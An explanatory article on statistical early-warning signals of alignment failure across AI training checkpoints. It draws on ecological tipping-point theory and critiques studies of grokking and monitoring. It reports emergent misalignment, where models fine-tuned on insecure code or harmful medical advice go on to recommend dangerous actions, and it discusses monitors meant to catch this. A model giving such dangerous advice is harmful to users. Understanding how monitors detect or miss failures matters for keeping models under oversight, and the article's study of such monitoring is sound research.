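# Which measurements could warn of a coming alignment failure: time series across AI training checkpoints and deployments

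## What is being measured, and where the idea of early warning comes from

An alignment failure occurs when an AI model behaves in ways that its developer did not intend and would not accept, such as giving dangerous advice or deceiving its users. Developers mostly look for such failures by testing a model at a few chosen moments, which can reveal a failure but gives little warning beforehand. An alternative comes from ecology, where researchers repeatedly measure the same quantity in a lake at risk and look for changes that precede the collapse of its ecosystem. Whether this can work for AI models depends on what developers measure, how they space the measurements, and how the failure comes about.

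### Checkpoints, releases and deployments

The models discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a list of billions of numbers. Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step, the program processes a batch of examples, computes how far its outputs were from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training begins with a long stage on general text, followed by narrower stages such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Eventually one checkpoint passes the developer's tests and becomes a released version. Its deployment is the period in which it serves real users, inside or outside the company.

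A monitored series is one quantity measured by a fixed procedure at successive checkpoints, model versions or dates. The weights change only a little between successive checkpoints of one training run, so a series across them follows a single changing model. The checkpoints also stay on disk, so a researcher who later thinks of a better measurement can go back and take it. Released versions may differ in almost every way at once, including model size and training data, and a later version may not be descended from an earlier one. A series across versions is also short, since a developer that releases four versions a year gets only four points a year.

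Within one deployment, the model's weights normally stay fixed over calendar time, but its users, their requests, and the standing instructions and tools the developer attaches to it change. A measurement tracked over a deployment can therefore rise entirely because new users are asking new things. Researchers can go back to earlier conversations only if someone kept them.

Four quantities are candidates for monitoring over time. The first is how much a model's behaviour varies when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. The second is how consistently the model describes itself, including its rules and likely actions, when asked repeatedly. The third is how far its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a fixed set of prompts, have drifted from their starting values. The fourth is the rate of rare policy violations, which is the share of outputs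 that a human or model grader judges to break the developer's rules.

### The failure that most experiments try to predict

To test a warning sign, a researcher needs to be able to produce a failure at a known time. Most of the experiments use emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. In one of their cases, they fine-tuned a model only on computer code with deliberate security holes, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands into a database. When someone then asked the model unrelated conversational questions, some of its answers recommended dangerous actions. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice has a similar effect. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) returns to the insecure-code case.

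Nghiem and colleagues measured this as a time series. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights and paused every ten training steps to collect answers to test questions. GPT-4o scored each answer for alignment. After discarding refusals, code and incoherent text, they took the share of remaining answers below a fixed score as the misalignment rate. They labelled a checkpoint dangerous when that rate exceeded 6 per cent, so the first such checkpoint marks the time of failure. One of their datasets, number sequences with evil associations, was meant to cause emergent misalignment but did not do so in any of the four models.

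Developers ordinarily watch the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but according to Nghiem and colleagues it largely fails to reflect the change. A model can get steadily better at the narrow task while its behavior elsewhere gets worse.

### A lake that tips

The hope of detecting such a change in advance is based on the theory of tipping points, whose best-documented example is the shallow lake. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) explains that a lake can be in either of two self-sustaining states under the same conditions. In the clear state, underwater plants hold the sediment down and affect nutrient cycling, which keeps the water clear, and clear water lets the plants grow. In the turbid state, loose sediment keeps plants from settling, while the available nutrients feed algal blooms.

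Suppose farms around a clear lake release a little more fertiliser each year. For a long time the water hardly changes. Then the nutrient load passes a level at which the plants can no longer maintain the conditions they need, and the lake turns turbid. The plants do not return until the load falls well below that level, because the turbid state now maintains itself. A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions causes a system's own feedback to push it into a different state.

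Dakos pictures the lake as a ball in a valley, with a second valley beyond a ridge. Wind, storms and warm summers jostle the ball, and it rolls back. As the nutrient load rises, the valley gets shallower and the ridge gets closer. The ball still rests near the bottom, so an observer who records only its average position sees little change, but it rolls back more slowly. This slower recovery from small disturbances in a system whose stable state is about to disappear is called critical slowing down.

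### Slowing down in two formulas

The argument needs only the behaviour of the system near its resting state. Let x be the distance from that state. Whatever the full equations are, for small x one can replace them by a straight line with slope λ, and add random disturbances:

dx = λx dt + σ dW

Here dW stands for independent random shocks, σ for their size, and λ for the pull back towards rest. In a stable system λ is negative, so without shocks a disturbance shrinks as e^(λt) and the recovery time is 1/|λ|.

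Dakos gives a small example of why λ should approach zero at a tipping point. Let a system with state z change at the rate γ(z − a)(z − b), where γ is a positive constant and a is smaller than b. The system has a stable resting state at a, but if z rises above b, it keeps growing. The slope at a is λ = −γ(b − a). As b approaches a, λ approaches zero, and the system returns to a more slowly after a small disturbance.

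Two measurable consequences follow. Over a short time dt, the average of x² changes by (2λ × the average of x² + σ²) dt: the pull removes some of the spread and the shocks put some back. The spread settles where the two balance, which gives

variance = σ²/(2|λ|)

For the other, take the system at some moment and wait for a time τ. The shocks still to come are independent of the present state and average to zero, so the expected remainder of x is x times e^(λτ). Hence

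autocorrelation at lag τ = e^(λτ)

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. As λ approaches zero from below, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches one. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) derives both results in full.

| Case | λ | σ | Recovery time | Variance | Autocorrelation at lag 1 |
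|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Close to tipping | −0.25 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Healthy, larger shocks | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |

When the pull falls to a quarter of its strength, the variance rises from 0.5 to 2 and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. The bottom row shows a false alarm. The shocks have doubled in size while the pull has kept its original strength, and the variance is 2, as it was near the tipping point. Only the autocorrelation distinguishes the two cases, which fits Dakos's finding, from analysis and simulation, that autocorrelation is the more robust of the two indicators.

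Setting σ = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but the straight-line approximation holds only while the fluctuations are small compared with the distance to the ridge. In Dakos's example with γ = 1, that distance shrinks from 1 to 0.25 between the first two rows. With σ = 0.1, the variances would be 0.005 and 0.02, and typical excursions would be about 0.07 and 0.14. The variance would still rise fourfold.

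Checkpoint readings are taken at discrete steps, so the discrete-time version applies. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system*, write each deviation as α times the previous one plus a fresh shock, where α = e^(λΔt) and Δt is the interval between readings. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then α, and the variance is σ²/(1 − α²), where σ is now the size of the shock per reading. Both still rise as λ approaches zero.

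### From a general symptom to a forecast

Wissel had already connected slower recovery with an approaching threshold in 1984. Scheffer and colleagues brought together this and later work from several fields in a 2009 review in *Nature*, and Dakos, a co-author, based a chapter of his thesis on it. They argued that systems near a tipping point share properties regardless of their details, so an observer might recognise the approach without a good model of the system. This was attractive because good models of lakes, climates and markets are mostly lacking. The signs they listed included slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation. They also included flickering, which doesn't depend on slowing down and happens when strong shocks push a system back and forth between its two states before it settles in the new one.

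The early evidence was retrospective. Dakos found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past. Because all eight records came from systems already known to have tipped, they can show that rising autocorrelation precedes collapse, but not how often it occurs without one.

Confidence in these indicators has since fallen. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, review some fifteen years of work and conclude that the classical indicators often fail to give reliable forecasts. Almost all the methods address one mechanism, in which a slow change in conditions removes the stable state while the noise is small and well-behaved. A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to follow, or because a single large shock pushes it out of its stable state, and slowing-down indicators were not designed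 for those cases. Which of these mechanisms AI training resembles, if any, is a separate question. The indicators can also give false alarms. When shocks are correlated in time and change in character, variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system that is nowhere near a tipping point, so even the more robust indicator in the table above can mislead.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared temperature records from honeybee hives that later collapsed with records from hives that survived, a comparison the climate records could not provide. They asked whether a colony can tip in a way that should produce slowing down, whether the available measurements can detect it, and whether detecting it helps to predict anything. Mathematical models of a colony can tip in this way, but in simulations,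 detecting the slowing down required longer and denser series than beekeepers usually have. In the real hives the expected trends did appear, but they barely separated the colonies that died from those that lived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though its predictive value was also modest. The study covers one species and uses an imperfect proxy for a colony's strength, but it shows that a signal can be predicted by a correct theory and detected in data without giving a useful warning.

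### Precursors, concurrent indicators and lead time

A precursor is a change in a monitored series that comes before the failure it warns of. A concurrent indicator changes at the same time as the failure, so it can detect the failure but not forecast it. In the lake, slower regrowth of the plants after each storm would be a precursor, while cloudy water is the failure itself. Lead time is the number of steps or days from the alarm to the failure. If an alarm sounds at training step 40 and the misalignment rate passes its threshold at step 70, the lead time is 30 steps. If the alarm sounds at step 80, the lead time is −10 steps.

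The lead time depends on two chosen thresholds, one for the alarm and one for the failure. If Nghiem and colleagues had counted a model as dangerous only above 20 per cent and left the alarm threshold unchanged, the failure would have come later in any run that reached that level, and the lead time would have grown with no improvement in the monitor. The spacing of readings also limits the precision of the lead time, because with a reading every ten steps nobody can tell a lead of one step from a lead of nine.

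Their own result shows how easily the two kinds of indicator can be confused. Their monitor, which tracks drift in internal representations, raised an alarm at or before the behavioural threshold in 20 of 24 dangerous runs. "At or before" includes a lead time of zero, so we can't tell from this figure in how many runs the monitor gave advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues also fitted it to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint as the reading, not at a later one. They propose using it to trigger behavioural tests that take far more resources, and a concurrent indicator is enough for that.

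How much lead time a warning must give depends on what can still be done when it arrives. A natural system such as a lake can't be reset to a saved state, so a late warning may be of no use. Warnings may well come late in systems with many interacting variables, where the classical indicators may emerge only very close to the threshold, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). A late warning matters less during training, because a developer who discovers the failure at step 70 can reload the checkpoint from step 60 and lose only ten steps of work. In a deployment, users have already received the harmful answers by the time a concurrent indicator moves.

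## When a series can warn in advance, and whether AI training meets the conditions

Saved checkpoints make a short lead time tolerable, but they don't create one. Whether any series moves before the failure depends on how the failure comes about. For critical slowing down, the argument rests on four premises:

1. The system sits near a stable state and returns to it after small disturbances.
2. Something gradually weakens that state before it disappears.
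3. The measured quantity responds to movement in the direction that is weakening.
4. There are enough readings before the change for a trend to stand out from the noise.

A lake under growing nutrient load plausibly meets the first two conditions, and a careful ecologist can try to meet the other two. Whether a model in training meets any of the four is an open question.

### The premises applied to training

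Late in training, when the loss has levelled off, a model can resemble the ball in the valley. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and the average over many batches pulls them back. When a developer starts fine-tuning on harmful data, however, the new examples move the weights from their old resting place towards a new one, so behaviour can change without any valley disappearing. The change can still look abrupt, for instance if answers turn harmful only once the weights have moved a certain distance, but there is no reason to expect recovery from small disturbances to slow down first. A warning would have to be based on the distance moved, and that would need its own evidence.

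In the lake, the growing nutrient load causes the gradual weakening. Training steps don't always play the same role in AI training, and grokking is an example. In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Although this is an improvement rather than a failure, it has become a common test case for forecasting because researchers can produce it at will in small models.

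*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) analyses grokking mathematically in a simple case, a linear classifier that learns to separate two noisy clouds of points. The outcome depends on d/N, the number of dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When d and N are both large, the classifier eventually generalises perfectly if d/N is below 1/2, and never does if it is above. Just below 1/2, the loss is nearly flat in some directions, so the classifier stays near the memorising solution for a long time before it generalises. This delay grows without limit as d/N approaches 1/2.

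Beck and colleagues compare this to critical slowing down. However, d/N stays the same throughout a run, so the run is close to the critical point from the first step rather than approaching it over time. That explains a long delay but gives no reason to expect a rising signal before the delay ends. Hastings and colleagues describe a similar case in ecology, where a system looks settled for a long time and then shifts even though no condition has changed.

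The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, causes a separate problem because developers usually change it on a schedule. Consider one weight near its resting value, where the loss has curvature h. Let η be the learning rate, and let each batch add an independent error of size s to the gradient. The deviation x then follows

next x = (1 − ηh)x + η × error

This has the same form as the discrete-time equation in the previous section, with α = 1 − ηh and shocks of size ηs. Therefore

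lag-1 autocorrelation = 1 − ηh

variance = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

| Case (s = 1) | η | h | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| Valley weakens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| Learning rate falls | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

A weaker valley and a lower learning rate raise the autocorrelation by the same amount. In this example the variance distinguishes them, because it rises about tenfold when the valley weakens and falls about tenfold when the learning rate drops. In the previous section, where larger shocks caused the false alarm, only the autocorrelation distinguished them from a weaker valley. A monitor therefore needs both statistics and a record of the learning rate. Real optimisers complicate this because many average gradients over several steps, which adds autocorrelation.

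The premise about the measured quantity is hard to satisfy in a model with billions of weights. Hastings and colleagues write the autocorrelation of any measured quantity as a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each pattern in which the system relaxes. Only the slowest pattern changes character near the threshold, and quantities differ in how much of it they contain. Suppose a researcher measures 0.1x + y, where x is the weakening direction and y is an unrelated, stable one with variance 0.5. If the variance of x quadruples from 0.5 to 2, the variance of the measurement rises by only 3 per cent, from 0.505 to 0.52, which few monitors would detect. The problem is worst when one system drives another and only the driven one is near its threshold, because a series taken from the driver then shows no sign that the threshold is approaching.

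A fine-tuning run can fail before many readings have been taken. With a reading every ten steps and a failure at step 70, there are at most seven readings from which to estimate a trend in variance or autocorrelation.

### Changes that arrive without a warning

If the valley keeps its shape and an unusual run of pushes carries the ball over the ridge, recovery time, variance and autocorrelation would not be expected to rise beforehand. Ecologists call this noise-induced tipping. A related case in physics is a first-order transition, in which two valleys exist side by side and changing conditions make the second deeper than the first. Neither valley needs to flatten, so the system can stay in the first until a disturbance carries it into the second. In a second-order transition, the valley flattens and recovery slows, which an observer can detect.

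*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) applies the picture of two valleys to grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner trained linear networks of 170 weights on a task with two features, and penalized large weights. For some penalty strengths, a network can settle in a state where it has learned one feature or in a better state where it has learned both. Starting from random weights, a network reached the better state in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). They then trapped a network in the one-feature state by first training it under a stronger penalty, and it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the other feature.

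The theory of such escapes, which comes from chemical reactions, gives the average wait τ as

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T

where τ₀ is a basic timescale, ΔE the height of the barrier and T the strength of the noise. In training, T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the wait followed the predicted straight line with an R² of 0.991. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.) This confirms the form of the law more than its size. The barrier they inferred from the waits was about 0.15, some fifty times the lowest barrier they calculated from the loss, a gap they attribute to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

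In the simplest version of this theory, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the network has been trapped. If the chance of escape is 1 in 5,000 per epoch, the expected wait is 5,000 epochs at the start and still 5,000 after 4,000 have passed. Measuring the trapped network more precisely doesn't help predict when it will escape. A developer could still estimate the probability of escape per epoch and how the settings affect it. For example, if the wait is 100 times the basic timescale, halving the learning rate raises it to 10,000 times. Signs may appear during the crossing itself, but they can't give more warning than the time the crossing takes.

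The same networks could produce slowing down if someone gradually raised the penalty, because the two-feature state would weaken and eventually vanish, like the clear lake. But the penalty stays fixed in the grokking experiments. Ersoy and Wiesner also created the trap deliberately, in networks too simple to memorise their examples, and they suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. So their result shows that a sudden change can come from noise, but not that ordinary grokking does.

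### A forecast based on spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* that the length of the delay is predictable. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, to add numbers modulo 97, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. The model saw a fifth of all possible sums and fitted them within about 500 steps, but it took an average of 14,360 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on the rest.

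Every 200 steps they fed the model the same 512 examples and recorded the 128 numbers in its last internal layer. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of these numbers give the amount of variation in each independent direction. If pₖ is direction k's share of the total, the spectral entropy is

H = −(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log 128

It equals 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when a single direction accounts for everything. H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the moment of generalisation. Truong and colleagues fitted the remaining time as

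remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, for example, this gives about 4,700 steps. The fit accounts for roughly half the variation in remaining time (R² = 0.543), and the reported 95 per cent interval for a single run is about ±6,000 steps.

The headline figures, an average error of 4.1 per cent and an average warning of 12,370 steps, describe different forecasts. The error applies to the forecast made one step before generalisation. The warning starts at the first moment the forecast came within 20 per cent of the right answer, which was about 2,000 steps into the run on average, and nobody can identify that moment until the run is over. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the length of an average run, so an early forecast can be right simply because most runs take about that long.

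Truong and colleagues compare seven predictors but leave out the natural comparison, a forecast from elapsed steps alone. I did a rough check with the five run lengths they list for a replication, assuming evenly spaced readings. A straight line in elapsed steps explains about 12 per cent of the variation in remaining time, or about 89 per cent without the one run that took 26,500 steps. Entropy is therefore useful if it can identify the unusually slow runs early, but we can't tell from an average error whether it can.

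They tested the forecast on unseen runs by fitting the formula to nine runs, predicting the tenth, and repeating this for each run in turn. All ten used the same model and task with different random seeds, and all ten eventually generalised. The test therefore measures only how well entropy predicts *when* a run will generalise, given that it will. The evidence is mixed on whether entropy predicts that a run will generalise at all. In a related experiment with 30 runs, two failed to generalise within 50,000 steps, and their entropy had not crossed the threshold either, as it shouldn't if entropy is a good predictor. But low entropy would have raised a false alarm when the researchers trained a simpler architecture, a multilayer perceptron, on a smaller version of the task. Entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, while accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

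A fall in entropy of more than 0.05 within five readings gives a more modest warning. It came before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. On a task about combining permutations, the same criterion gave warning in 5 of 10 runs. The threshold of 0.609 works less well as an alarm because it is the average entropy at generalisation. Individual runs generalised at entropies from 0.584 to 0.654, so a run at the upper end generalises before it reaches the threshold. The signal also differs from critical slowing down, to which Truong and colleagues compare it. Their formula implies that entropy falls faster as it approaches the threshold, and it describes a trend in the level of a quantity rather than how fast the model recovers from a disturbance.

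Other studies of grokking report different signals. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) presents early peaks in a measure of joint information between neurons as a predictor of whether a network will grok. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, describes earlier experiments in which the loss surface began to curve much more sharply, in directions across the training path, 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised.

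*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) included runs that never generalised. Wang simulated how disturbances cascade through a model's gradients and measured how quickly the largest cascade grows with model size. On this measure, runs that later generalised separated from the others 100 to 200 epochs beforehand. But the crossing that Wang identifies with grokking is visible only when the runs are aligned by the epoch at which each one generalised, and the calculation combines models of several sizes. A developer watching one live run doesn't know when it will generalise and doesn't have the other models the calculation needs.

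An experiment that takes fairly little compute could distinguish hidden progress from noise-driven escape. Researchers would continue training many times from a checkpoint saved in the middle of the delay, with the batches in a different order each time. If hidden progress determines when the delay ends, the remaining time should be similar across runs and shorter for later checkpoints. If noise determines it, the remaining time should vary widely between runs, but its average should be the same for every checkpoint in the delay.

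### Losses that begin to move together

In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a signal that does not depend on a particular task. They choose a fixed set of examples and record the loss on each at regular intervals during training. They then compute the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window of recent readings. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly groups of examples fluctuate together. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of those eigenvalues. A second statistic, the participation ratio, estimates how many independent patterns are involved.

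Take four examples whose losses each have variance 1. If the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 4. If they fluctuate identically, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so the heat capacity is 3 and the ratio is 1. The reasoning is that a new ability affects many examples at once. When training begins to move the weights in a direction that helps with all of them, their losses should start to fluctuate together, possibly before any loss clearly improves.

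Hennick and Corlouer say they have proved that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. The proof covers the favourable case, in which the valley flattens. They tested the method on learning in deep linear networks, grokking, emergent misalignment, and the formation of induction heads, which are components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The researchers already knew of these transitions and could reproduce and date them independently, so the tests show whether a peak accompanies a transition but not how often a peak appears without one.

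The signal also concerns capabilities in general, as the title of the post introducing the preprint, *Early Warning Signals for Capabilities During Training*, shows. A peak indicates that the model is reorganising, but a developer would have to inspect the affected examples to learn whether the result is better arithmetic or harmful advice. There may be no peak if none of the chosen examples involves the behaviour that is about to change. Noise can also inflate the measurements. If every loss fluctuates twice as much, perhaps because the learning rate has risen, each eigenvalue grows fourfold and any non-zero heat capacity grows sixteenfold. The participation ratio stays the same, so it provides a partial check.

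### False alarms and the prosecutor's fallacy

Correlated noise can cause a convincing false alarm. Suppose a system keeps half of each deviation from one reading to the next, so that α = 0.5, and each shock carries over a fraction φ of the previous shock. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then (α + φ)/(1 + αφ). If φ rises from 0 to 0.5 while the typical size of the shocks stays the same, the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the variance grows by two-thirds, even though the pull towards the stable state has not weakened. Something similar could happen in training if the data loader began to serve batches grouped by topic.

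The difficulty remains when a trained detector replaces the formulas. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, studied neural networks that learn from examples to recognise approaching transitions. Swapping the sources of the training and test data often changed performance dramatically. A detector that works on new runs of one system may therefore fail on another system, just as the entropy threshold failed when the architecture changed.

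In 2012, when most of the evidence for early warning came from historical collapses, Boettiger and Hastings identified a subtler error, which they called the prosecutor's fallacy. The error is to treat the share of collapses that were preceded by a signal as the chance that a signal will be followed by a collapse. The name comes from the courtroom mistake of confusing the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence.

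Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training runs go wrong, and that a signal appears in 90 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the benign runs. A researcher who studies only the failures finds the signal in 45 of 50 cases, so it looks reliable. But a developer who monitors all the runs gets 45 true alarms and 380 false ones, so only about 11 per cent of the alarms are right.

Selecting only systems that collapsed can create a false warning signal. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The usual indicators gave an elevated rate of false positives in this group, probably because a chance collapse requires a run of pushes in the same direction. Such a run produces a large, persistent excursion before the collapse, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though the system is not approaching a threshold.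 Grokking studies are open to the same bias if they analyse only runs that grokked and align them by when the change occurred.

### The test for a claimed precursor

These failures largely determine what a fair test must contain. The researcher should fix the measurement, the alarm threshold and the definition of failure before looking at the test runs. Those runs must not have been used to set any of the three, and some should use a different model or dataset, since a new random seed alone adds little novelty.

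Many of the runs must also stay benign. They should last as long as the dangerous ones, follow the same learning-rate schedule and change the weights by a comparable amount. Otherwise, a monitor could pass by detecting any fine-tuning. The dataset of evil number sequences, which never caused emergent misalignment, is a useful benign case. If ten benign runs produce no false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes 59 such runs without an alarm to bring that limit below 5 per cent.

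The researcher should then report the lead time for every dangerous run, noting where it was negative or where no alarm came, along with the number of false alarms. An average over only the successful warnings would leave out the late and missing alarms, which matter most. The researcher should count alarms with a lead time of zero separately. The proposed precursor should also beat forecasts that need no access to the model, such as one based only on elapsed steps and the learning rate.

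If noise drives a failure, even an excellent monitor cannot predict exactly when it will happen. The monitor should instead give a probability of failure within a set period, such as the next thousand steps. A researcher can test these probabilities by collecting all the 10 per cent forecasts and checking whether about one in ten were followed by a failure within that period.

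## Variation in behaviour when prompts are reworded

A model that answers safely only when a question is phrased a certain way seems less secure than one that answers safely however the question is phrased. This suggests that a model's behaviour may begin to depend more on wording before the model starts to misbehave often.

To track how behaviour varies with wording, a researcher chooses a fixed set of scenarios, such as a user asking for a quick way to make money, and writes several rewordings of each. At every checkpoint, the researcher samples several answers to each prompt, and a grader decides whether each answer is a violation.

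The rewordings must all test the same thing. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), they should keep the task, any inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. "How do I make a quick buck?" and "What's a fast way to earn some money?" meet these conditions, but a version that also asks for the answer as computer code fails because it changes the answer format.

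### Four sources of variance

Record each verdict as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The total variance of the verdicts then has four parts:

total variance = V_scenario + V_wording + V_sample + V_grader

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| V_scenario | Variance of the average violation rate from one scenario to another |
| V_wording | Variance of the violation rate between rewordings of one scenario, averaged over scenarios |
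| V_sample | Variance between answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts |
| V_grader | Variance between repeated verdicts on the same answer, averaged over answers |

Suppose two scenarios have two wordings each, with violation rates of 0 and 20 per cent in the first scenario and 20 and 60 per cent in the second. The scenario averages are 10 and 40 per cent, so V_scenario is 0.0225. The rates for the wordings lie 10 points either side of the average in the first scenario and 20 points in the second, so V_wording is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The total variance is 0.1875. If the grader always gives the same answer the same verdict, V_grader is 0 and the remaining 0.14, about three-quarters of the total, comes from randomness in sampling the answers.

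If a model answers each prompt only once, evaluators cannot separate the effect of the wording from random variation in sampling. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects test scores, runs each rewording once, so the share it attributes to prompts is an upper bound. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs because a single run gives no estimate of the noise.

Another approach is to remove the sampling when comparing wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the spread over 10 random seeds with one wording, then over 30 wordings at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word. This may suit survey questions, but a violation that occurs 5 per cent of the time will usually not appear at temperature 0 under any wording. The paper also treats the spread over seeds as undefined rather than zero when refusals leave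 fewer than two valid answers. This rule is worth copying because it prevents a model that refuses everything from looking perfectly stable.

V_grader can be misleadingly small. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model graded the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, which would produce a perfect reliability coefficient however bad the grader was. Rewording the grader's instructions reveals variance that repeated grading with the same instructions does not. Measured misalignment rates also depend on the choice of grader and scoring rule. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical outputs and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A monitored series therefore needs the same grader and scoring rule throughout.

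How much of the variance comes from the prompt and how much from repeated sampling depends on the behaviour. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares twelve models on ten prompts. The prompt accounts for 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of ideas, and repeated sampling from one model accounts for 11 per cent. For fluency, repeated sampling accounts for 34 per cent. The prompts represent different strategies, so paraphrases of a single prompt might account for less of the variance.

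### Variation across prompts and fluctuation over time

Critical slowing down concerns how a system moves over time. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated systems under a slowly changing condition and took 100 samples of the state at each value of that condition. The samples differ because the system keeps moving around its resting state.

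The weights of a saved checkpoint are fixed, so the violation rates for two wordings differ because the inputs differ. To match Masuda's measurement more closely, a researcher could train many copies of a model to the same step, with the batches in a different order each time, and measure the spread between copies. The researcher could also follow the violation rate of one run over many readings and study its fluctuations around the trend.

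Sampling noise makes those fluctuations hard to see. With 400 answers per reading and a rate of 5 per cent, sampling alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Suppose the true rate also fluctuates, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the variance of that fluctuation rises fourfold, as in the earlier example of a system close to tipping, the variance of the measured rate rises by only about half.

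Averaging results over consecutive checkpoints can make a difference between training runs easier to detect, but it would also smooth away the fluctuations that a slowing-down monitor uses. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs on 500 coding problems. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5. Wang also points out that a training curve on fixed questions shows sampling noise but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

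Of the four parts, only V_wording could plausibly reflect a weakening stable state. V_sample depends on the temperature setting, V_grader on the grader, and V_scenario on which requests the researcher included. A rewording resembles a small disturbance. In the equation for the lake, a constant push f moves the resting state by f/|λ|, where |λ| is the strength of the pull back to that state. If |λ| falls to a quarter of its value, the same pushes move the system four times as far, and the variance of the displacements is sixteen times as large.

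The analogy with critical slowing down fails because rewording a prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so it does not test how strongly training pulls on the weights. A high V_wording may show that the model is near a boundary between two behaviours, which a small change in input is enough to cross. That could still be a useful warning, but it needs separate evidence because the theory of critical slowing down does not support it.

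### When variance only follows the rate

For a yes/no behaviour that occurs at rate p, the total variance is p(1 − p). If the rate rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, the variance rises about ninefold, from 0.0099 to 0.09, even if the behaviour is equally common under every wording. Because total variance depends only on the violation rate, plotting it adds no information about the effect of rewording.

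Masuda's method is meant to screen out the false alarms that growing shocks cause. It raises an alarm only if the accelerating curve that theory predicts fits the variance much better than a straight line at three readings in a row. The first fit uses eight readings, so the earliest possible alarm comes at the tenth. That would be too late for the fine-tuning run in the earlier example, which failed after seven. A violation rate that accelerates for some other reason could also bend the variance curve upwards and set off the alarm.

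A better remedy is to separate the variance between prompts from the rest of the variance. For example, two models might both misbehave 5 per cent of the time over many rewordings of one scenario. One could misbehave 5 per cent of the time on every wording, while the other misbehaves half the time on a tenth of the wordings and never on the other wordings.

| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
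| Total variance | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| True between-prompt variance | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0 | 0.47 |
| Apparent between-prompt variance, five answers per prompt | 0.0095 | 0.0275 |

For the patchy model, the between-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. The intraclass correlation is the between-prompt variance divided by the total variance, which equals the correlation between the verdicts on two answers to the same prompt. After one violation, another on the same wording is much more likely in the patchy model but no more likely in the even model.

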